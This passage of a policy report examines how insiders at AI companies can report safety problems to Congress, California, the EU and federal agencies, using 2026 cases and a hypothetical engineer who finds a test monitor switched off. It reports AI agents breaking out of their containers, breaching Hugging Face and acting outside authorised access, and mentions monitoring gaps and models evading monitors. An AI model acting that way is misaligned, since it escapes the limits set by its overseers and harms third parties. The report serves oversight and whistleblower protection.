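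House Speaker Mike Johnson gave no sign of planning a broad AI bill, and the House had only four working days left before the November election. Some lawmakers also doubted Coxon. A committee's ranking member told Solender anonymously that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee because it would save their staff from studying AI in depth.

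Coxon's post was public and made a general prediction about the industry, so it needed no intake or vetting. It also gave investigators little to check, because a prediction about the end of the decade, unlike a claim about a particular test, has no logs that a committee can request or subpoena. His resignation therefore led mainly to proposals for new laws.

New York City Council speaker Julie Menin invited former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to a hearing on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). It is unclear whether any congressional committee has invited him.

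In remarks that KKC published, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo argued that insiders need a less drastic option than resigning in public, one "where you can keep your job and quietly talk to relevant regulators".

### Questions about the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and lawmakers then wrote to the company. Congress did not learn about the breach from a whistleblower.

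On 3 August, the leaders of a House Homeland Security subcommittee, one from each party, asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). A week later, Rep. Casar and dozens of other members asked OpenAI for its logs. The same day, he led a separate letter asking Johnson to hold hearings with AI companies' chief executives (Rep. Casar's office, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026).

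OpenAI replied to Casar on 31 August. It said its engineers were working on a way to shut down misbehaving systems automatically. For now, it said, alerts went to staff, who would pause an activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes (The Next Web (2026)).

Two days later, Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply insufficient because the company had not released the logs. OpenAI had instead pointed him to reviews by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. Casar objected that the reviewers had only six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period began a month after OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on their own) first broke through the company's internet boundary on 26 May.

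He also listed questions OpenAI had not answered. He asked how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access during training or testing, and what risk level the company had assigned them before the evaluation. He also asked about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, which OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied. An employee on the relevant team could probably have answered several of these questions from memory.

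Anthropic had received a similar letter about its own security lapses. Rep. Casar's office said in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that Anthropic also withheld its logs and did not say how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container.

Senators from both parties wrote to OpenAI the following week. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent 16 questions and asked for records by 1 October (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. A spokesperson said OpenAI had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (ABC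 News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

Richard Blumenthal's letter is the clearest record of where a senator got his information. Blumenthal (2026) cited METR's review, the *Times*, a website by researchers who had found the agents' posts, a thread on the discussion site Hacker News and two posts on X. He also quoted an unnamed OpenAI employee, who had told *Time* magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company, and he formally asked OpenAI to list all such incidents. He did not mention any contact with the employee.

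One of the posts on X came from the account of Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher. Blumenthal cited it for the company's disclosure that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was "less monitorable". OpenAI dismissed Korbak within about a month. There is no public evidence that the citation contributed to his dismissal. Still, an employee who discusses even published findings online may be cited in a senator's footnotes without ever contacting Congress.

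Blumenthal asked for answers by 24 September. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave them or sent Hawley the records he wanted. Blumenthal may soon be able to compel answers by subpoena, because he is in line to chair the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say it punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI has called their conduct a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

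OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the company found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave more detail in an open letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking a story about new model designs to The Information, a technology news site. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and they say he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring.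 They say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and kept his managers informed. Wang had authorised access to an executive's email for recruiting. They say she accidentally opened a sensitive message after asking for that access to end, and reported it within minutes.

The two sides may partly disagree about what the rules were. OpenAI could sincerely regard as sensitive something that Balesni thought he had made safe to share. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies in force when the researchers sent them. The open letter focuses on unclear rules and the fear that the dismissals have caused among the three researchers' former colleagues. It does not say that OpenAI fired the three for raising concerns.

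None of the three is known to have taken evidence to Congress. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not have helped them, because it does not list outside safety groups as recipients. The case is still a warning to anyone who does write to Congress, because House Oversight Democrats advise sources to use Signal with disappearing messages, and an employer that finds this setting on an employee's phone may take it as a sign of something to hide.

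On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about OpenAI's dismissal of three people they called "apparent whistleblowers". Their letter had 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked the company to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information.

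Casar and his colleagues also raised an earlier warning, which they had learned about from the *Times*. Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers noted that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply of 31 August. Without the newspaper, they might not have known about the omission.

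At about the same time, OpenAI said it had replayed the breach with new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. If so, better monitoring could have warned the company, which suggests that the two employees had identified a real weakness.

The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have sent one privately.

### Anonymous alarms in November

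On 24 November, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their companies could not safely release their most powerful models. Its reporters had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Within about a day, four senators had demanded action, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026).

Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, called for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year. Sanders called for an immediate pause in advanced AI development, and Van Hollen said Congress had to step up.

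The number of sources makes the report hard to dismiss as one person's grievance. But the senators cannot question people whose names only reporters know, and the employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought engineers could fix the problem, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

### Routes and results

The table leaves out the dismissals, which were a response to contact with outsiders, and the breach itself, which OpenAI disclosed.

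| Warning | First public route | Office that acted | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts deter whistleblowers (2024) | News reports on the letter to the SEC, which Grassley's office also had | Grassley | Letter to OpenAI; the company says it fixed the contracts |
| AI companies avoid oversight and need to protect whistleblowers (2024) | Open letter | Warren and Trahan | Letter to OpenAI |
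| OpenAI rushed safety tests (2024) | *Washington Post* | Schatz and four other senators | Letter to OpenAI; the company denied cutting corners |
| AI could kill everyone (Coxon, 2026) | Post on X | Dozens of members | Proposed bills and a proposed select committee |
| OpenAI had earlier incidents like the Hugging Face breach (2026) | *Time* | Blumenthal | Letter to OpenAI; no known answer |
| OpenAI monitored its tests poorly (2026) | *New York Times* | Casar and 19 other House Democrats | Letter to OpenAI; no known answer |
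| The newest models may be unsafe to release (2026) | Axios | Kelly, Schatz, Van Hollen and Sanders | Public statements |

### What the public cases leave out

These cases cannot show how often private intake works, because confidential reports are meant to stay out of public view. If an engineer confidentially told a committee about a faulty monitor and the company fixed it after the committee called, nobody outside would hear of it. Grassley has said that some of his office's cases never become public. Public cases may also overrepresent failures, because people have more reason to go to a reporter when an office ignores them.

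An office that cites press reports in a letter may also have had an inside source. Staff who want to protect an engineer should cite a newspaper for any fact it has already published. Blumenthal or Casar could have had private help in choosing what to ask, and readers could not tell from a well-written letter.

In the Hugging Face case, the two employees warned OpenAI's executives months before the breach, but the first known letter from Congress about it came on 3 August, after OpenAI had disclosed the breach. If anyone had told a congressional office about the weak monitoring earlier, the report led to no public action before the breach.

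## Can these offices handle a technical AI safety report?

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works for an AI developer that is testing an unreleased model. The company uses a monitor, a program that watches the model and alerts staff if it tries something dangerous. She finds that someone switched the monitor off for a whole weekend of tests. Her evidence is a settings file that lists the monitor as disabled and a log with no monitor entries from Friday evening to Monday morning. Only five people, including her, know about this. It is early December 2026, and she wants Congress to find out what happened before the company releases the model.

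Few people in Congress could judge the whistleblower's technical evidence, and nobody there has a duty to try. Her best chance is to have a lawyer approach a committee. Even then, the committee would probably need outside help to understand the company's response.

### Reading the evidence

A settings file marked "disabled" doesn't prove the allegation, though a caseworker might think it does. Another setting may have overridden it, or the monitor may have worked while the system that records its output failed. The team may also have turned the monitor off deliberately to see how the model behaved without it, in a sealed environment with a second monitor running outside. The company would probably offer one of these explanations in its first reply.

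Someone testing that reply would need a record of who changed which settings and when. They would also need to know what the model could reach that weekend. A model with no internet access and no tools could do little harm unwatched, but one that could run code and connect to other computers might have done what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face. Finally, they would need to know whether the company relied on that weekend's results when it judged the model safe.

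A good investigator can request all these records without knowing how to interpret them, as long as someone tells her which ones exist. Interpreting them requires someone who has run such tests.

### Four ways to bring the report to Congress

The easiest place for the engineer to start is her own House representative's web form. If the staff recognise her message as a whistleblower's report and not another opinion about AI, they can ask the Ombuds how to handle it. The representative can write to the company, though a letter from the local member would hint that the source lives in the district. The office could help most by introducing her to a committee. Many staff may be able to read her message, so she should say only that she has first-hand knowledge of a safety problem at an AI company and would like a call.

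In December 2026, the House Science Committee Democrats' tip line is a better choice than a minority tip line would normally be. Minority staff cannot compel a company to produce anything, but these Democrats should control the committee from 3 January. Staff who read her report now would have a month to understand it before their chair could issue a subpoena. Their tip line is also the one closest to her subject.

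Senator Grassley's investigators have more practice with whistleblowers than anyone else in Congress, but he is about to lose the Senate Judiciary chair. He also signed the ten senators' letter to Meta, and a single footnote like the ones in that letter could identify the engineer, because only five people could be the source.

If she hires a lawyer, the lawyer can call a committee's counsel without naming her or the company. He might say that a client has first-hand evidence that a safeguard was off during tests of an unreleased model. He can then ask who would read the technical records, whether the committee would put its confidentiality terms in writing, and whether it would open a formal investigation, which would strengthen its constitutional protection. If the answers are poor, he can try another committee, and the first will have learned almost nothing about her. The drawback is that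 she may need days or weeks to find a lawyer who knows both whistleblower law and Congress.

The table rates each route for this case, as things stand in December 2026.

| | House member's web form | Minority tip line (House Science) | Senate chair's staff (Judiciary) | Committee, through a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | Poor: caseworkers mostly handle benefits and visas | Fair: staff know research policy, but may not know AI testing | Poor to fair: skilled investigators, mostly used to government cases | Fair to good: the lawyer can choose the committee and bring an expert |
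| Speed | Poor: the report still has to reach a committee | Fair: the right staff read it first, but are preparing to take over the committee | Fair: staff can send a letter quickly, but have many other cases | Fair: slow to start, quicker once staff have a clear summary |
| Power to obtain company records | Poor: letters only | Poor now, good from January | Fair: a subpoena needs the ranking member or a vote | Good if the chair agrees to act |
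| Protection of identity | Poor to fair: depends on who can open the form | Fair: one party's staff see it | Fair: experienced staff, but the Meta letter is a warning | Good: staff need not know her name at first |
| Jurisdiction | Poor, unless the member sits on a relevant committee | Good for research and standards | Partial | Good: the lawyer can check before saying much |
| Continuity | Poor if the member is leaving, otherwise fair | Good: the staff should gain power in January | Poor: many staff may leave in January | Fair: the lawyer keeps the file if staff change |

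Her lawyer should probably start with the Democratic staff of the House Science Committee. If they are not interested, he could try the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose chair can issue subpoenas alone. Blumenthal, who is in line to become chair, has already asked OpenAI about earlier incidents.

Whichever committee takes the case could best protect her by sending every leading developer the same request for the full history of monitor settings during internal tests this year. Casar has already publicly asked OpenAI about reports of disconnected monitors, so the request would look like a natural follow-up. If her company left out the weekend, the committee would know only because she had told it, and confronting the company would reveal that the committee had a source. The committee would do better to keep demanding the complete history until the company provides its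 own records of the weekend.

### Congress's technical staff

Nobody appears to publish a count of committee staff with technical training. A speaker at a House Science Committee hearing in the 116th Congress (2019–2020) said that many of the committee's expert staff had PhDs and that they helped members' personal offices and sometimes other committees. But a PhD in a field like chemistry would not help much in reading a monitor log. The same speaker said these staff did not replace the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

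Committees also have 33% fewer staff than in 1994, according to R Street Institute's *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress*. In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, 81% of senior congressional staff called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had.

Fellowships supply some of the technical expertise these offices lack. TechCongress (2026) brought 16 technologists to Washington in January 2026 and splits its fellows equally between the parties. Congress has about 600 member and committee offices, so there is roughly one of these fellows for every 40 offices. TechCongress has placed more than 130 people, and 35 have become permanent staff, including a technical policy adviser to the Senate Homeland Security Committee whose portfolio covers AI. The Permanent Subcommittee on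 Investigations belongs to that committee, so the whistleblower's lawyer could ask whether the adviser would be available. Many other fellows specialise in other subjects, such as climate or defence technology.

The fellowship calendar is unhelpful to a source who comes forward in December, when the 2026 fellows are near the end of their year. If the next group follows the same timetable, they will arrive in January and join offices in February or March. Control of the committees will change at about the same time, so a committee could have new powers but nobody to read the records it obtains.

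GAO has the largest technical staff working for Congress. Its science and technology team had 49 people in 2019 and expected to have 175 in 2025, including 41 with PhDs, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). *Science and Technology* lists the team's fields as microbiology, materials chemistry and aerospace engineering, but a separate Innovation Lab of 15 people builds data science tools and helps with reports on AI. The team gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. GAO has also assigned senior officials as contacts for members who don't lead a committee or subcommittee, so the engineer's own representative could ask for help too.

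GAO is probably the best source of advice already inside Congress. However, explaining how AI monitoring works is different from examining one company's logs, and GAO's published description of its services does not mention reviewing a whistleblower's evidence.

The Congressional Research Service is better placed to explain the law and policy. Its *Science and Technology Issues for the 119th Congress* covers a wide range of technologies and notes that many committees share responsibility for them. The service's analysts could tell a committee what federal agencies expect of AI testing, but few of them are likely to have run such a test.

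Once a committee has obtained company records, it can at least search them. The Levin Center's *House eDiscovery Software* describes a document-review system available to all House committees. Eleven committees had enrolled and were using it for about 50 investigations. Staff could use the software to find every email that mentions the monitor, but they would have to judge for themselves whether an engineer's reason for switching it off made sense.

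### Getting advice without exposing the source

Staff can consult any of these people safely if they ask about the type of evidence and leave out the details of the case. For example, they can ask, "What could explain a gap in a monitoring log, and which records would settle it?" without revealing anything about the engineer. But if they ask why a company would switch off its monitor for a weekend in November, an adviser with friends at the company might be able to identify the engineer. AI safety is a small field, and the adviser may have worked with one of the five people who know about it.

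A committee can learn a lot by asking an expert general questions. Before anyone has seen a document, the expert could list the innocent explanations and the record that would confirm or rule out each one. The staff could then put that list to the engineer through her lawyer and use her answers to decide what to demand from the company. The expert need not know that a whistleblower exists.

The risk grows when the records arrive and someone has to read them. By then the committee should have obtained them from the company, so the records themselves won't point to her. But the reader may still see the names of the five people, so staff should first check whether he has worked for the company or hopes to.

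According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, committees also use temporary staff called detailees, who often have specific technical expertise. Many are on loan from federal agencies and will return to them. Clause 21 may not bind temporary staff or consultants, so each should sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing a report.

### California

California's SB 53 is the law that comes closest to her case. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a violation of that law to a government agency, including a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. If the company committed in its framework to monitoring during internal tests, the disabled monitor could be a violation, and she would not have to prove that it endangered anyone.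 She should read the framework before she contacts anybody.

If the framework does not mention monitoring, she would have to rely on a narrower protection for warnings about catastrophic risk. This covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". A model deceiving its developer to get round a monitor could count as such an incident, but a manager switching the monitor off apparently would not.

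She could report to California's Attorney General, who can enforce SB 53. But LawAI says the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act if nobody has broken the law, and that both his office and the state's Office of Emergency Services need specialist expertise to evaluate such reports. The law does not require either office to keep a source's identity confidential, but it does exempt reports by covered employees from public records requests (California Legislature, *CA SB53*).

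California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) may have records that would help check her account. According to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large developers must regularly send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If the company told the state that it monitored all such use, her settings file would contradict that claim. A false statement of that kind could itself be a violation.

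Early experience with the law is discouraging. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the Hugging Face breach to be below the threshold for reporting. If a real break-in fell below the threshold, officials are unlikely to be alarmed by a weekend without a monitor and with no known harm. Still, Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that much depends on how the state interprets the law.

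California may soon ask for more power. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends compulsory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and authority to order an emergency shutdown. These were only proposals in late November. If adopted, they would allow a state official to order a company to stop using a model, which no member of Congress can do.

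An employee who writes only to Congress may also lose a protection under California law. SB 53 protects warnings of catastrophic risk to a "federal authority", but LawAI notes that this may not include members of Congress. A report to California's Attorney General could therefore give her a retaliation claim that the same report to a senator would not. She should ask her lawyer about sending both, though more people would then know about her. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is very little for a large AI company, but she could also sue for damages.

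### The EU and the US testing centre

Unlike congressional offices, the EU has solved the problem of how to ask an anonymous whistleblower follow-up questions. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a developer report anonymously, attach documents and answer questions through a secure inbox. The engineer could explain what a setting means without giving her name. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* adds that contractors and shareholders can use it too. Reports go to the AI Office, the Commission's centre of AI expertise, which enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models.

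But the AI Office deals with breaches of that Act, which exempts testing before a model goes on the market, so the company could argue that the whole weekend falls outside the law. According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, the legal protection applies only from August 2026, and European rules probably would not stop a California employer from dismissing her. AIWI says American insiders may qualify for protection through the SEC, and advises anyone thinking of using the tool to see a pro bono lawyer first.

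The US Commerce Department has an AI testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff evaluate AI models and could probably make sense of her logs. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government and lists no enforcement powers or whistleblower channel. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that its responsibilities have no basis in statute. CAISSI tests American companies' models under voluntary agreements, so it has an obvious reason not to upset those companies over an anonymous tip.

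The centre is also short of money and independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that two former officials told the Associated Press the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. In early November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In June, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) had already cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House was reining in the centre.

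Although CAISI is the obvious federal body to ask for help with this case, a committee should be careful about doing so, because a specific question could reach both the company and the White House.

### The case for and against Congress

The state of CAISSI is a good argument for going to Congress. The president cannot dismiss a committee chair or tell her to stop publishing. From January, Democrats will run committees in both chambers under a Republican president, so they will have a motive to ask about risks that his administration has left to the companies. In September, according to ABC News, Trump asked AI companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will check on them.

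Congress can also investigate conduct that is dangerous but legal. If the company's framework does not mention monitoring, California may have no violation to pursue. Even then, a committee can investigate if the subject is within its jurisdiction and its chair is interested. It can demand the settings history and question the managers who made the change. A company that lies to a committee's investigation commits a federal crime, so its account would be more credible than a press statement.

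She is still exposed because no one broke the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not fully solve this even if it passed, since Princeton CITP has argued that the bill's definition of an AI violation should expressly include a company's failure to follow its own safety protocols. A disabled monitor could easily be such a failure.

The main argument against reporting to Congress is that it would probably act too slowly. The company might finish its tests and release the model while staff were still working out what the log meant. A committee cannot order the company to switch the monitor back on or delay the release. It can only make the company explain itself, and a company that resists a subpoena can take months to produce its records. Congress can also drop the matter. The incoming chairs have long lists of priorities, and most of them would be less interested in a monitor that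 was off for a weekend than in a model that had escaped.

Politics could also damage the report. If only Democrats take up her evidence, people could end up arguing about motives instead of the settings history.

On balance, Congress is a reasonable choice for a whistleblower who wants to force the company to account for what it did, but a poor one if she needs someone to act this week. If she believes the model could cause serious harm within days, her lawyer should contact the Attorney General or law enforcement at once and tell the committee afterwards.

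### What would help

A technical reviewer shared by committees would help most. The document-review system is a useful precedent, because a committee's majority and minority both use it without seeing each other's research. A reviewer could likewise report only to the staff who asked for the review. The post would fit better in GAO than in the Ombuds, because GAO serves both chambers and already has the Innovation Lab. GAO usually publishes its reports, so it would need a firm rule that these reviews stay confidential.

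Two reviewers would cost about $400,000 a year at the Ombuds' average of just under $200,000 per employee, only slightly more than the unspent money the Ombuds gave up in 2025. Recruiting them would be harder than funding them, because AI companies pay far more, and someone who plans to return to one should not be reading evidence against it. Two people also could not keep up with cases from every committee, so Congress would have to decide whose cases came first.

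The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* proposes something larger, a general hub for technical questions. It argues that Congress lacks the tools to handle pressing ones, and notes that GAO and the Congressional Research Service lost about a third of their employees between 1994 and 2015. GAO's science team has grown considerably since then. A general hub would help Congress write laws, but it would do little for the engineer unless someone there could take a confidential call about a log.

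An AI intake guide would be much cheaper, and the Ombuds could write one in a few weeks with technical help. A caseworker needs only a handful of questions for a case like this. Has the company released the model, and if not, when does it plan to? What was the safeguard supposed to catch? Could the model reach the internet? How many people could have seen the evidence, and how many opened it? What would the company say in its defence? The guide should also list which committees to suggest. The caseworker would not be able to judge the answers, but she would know not to file the message with the opinion mail.

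The guide could borrow from work on California's law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) lists how to triage information about AI incidents as one of the choices the state must make early. Congressional offices face the same choice with less technical help, and could adopt the method California chooses.

A Senate support office would help less with this problem. It could teach a senator's staff to keep exhibit numbers out of a letter, which might well save the engineer's job. But if it copied the House office, it would employ nobody who could interpret the settings file. The Senate would gain more from access to a shared reviewer at GAO, and either chamber could create one without waiting for the other.

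The engineer can't wait for any of this, but she can have a lawyer and an independent expert review her account before Congress sees it. She should find the lawyer first and have the lawyer hire the expert, because attorney-client privilege is then more likely to cover what the expert learns. She should not message the expert directly. OpenAI dismissed three researchers after finding Signal chats with an outside safety researcher, and an employer could treat her contact with an expert the same way.

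Finding a suitable expert may become easier in California. A newly signed state law, AB 1405, will create a registry of AI auditors and set standards for their independence, according to the Governor of California. Until the registry exists, the lawyer will have to ask experts about their conflicts of interest.

The expert should work from a written description, without company files and preferably without the company's name. He could then give the committee one page listing what the engineer saw, the possible innocent explanations, and the records that would show whether any of those explanations is true. A committee lawyer with no technical training could turn that page into a document request in an afternoon. If the expert thinks the monitor was probably off for a good reason, the engineer has lost a few days and can raise the question at work instead.
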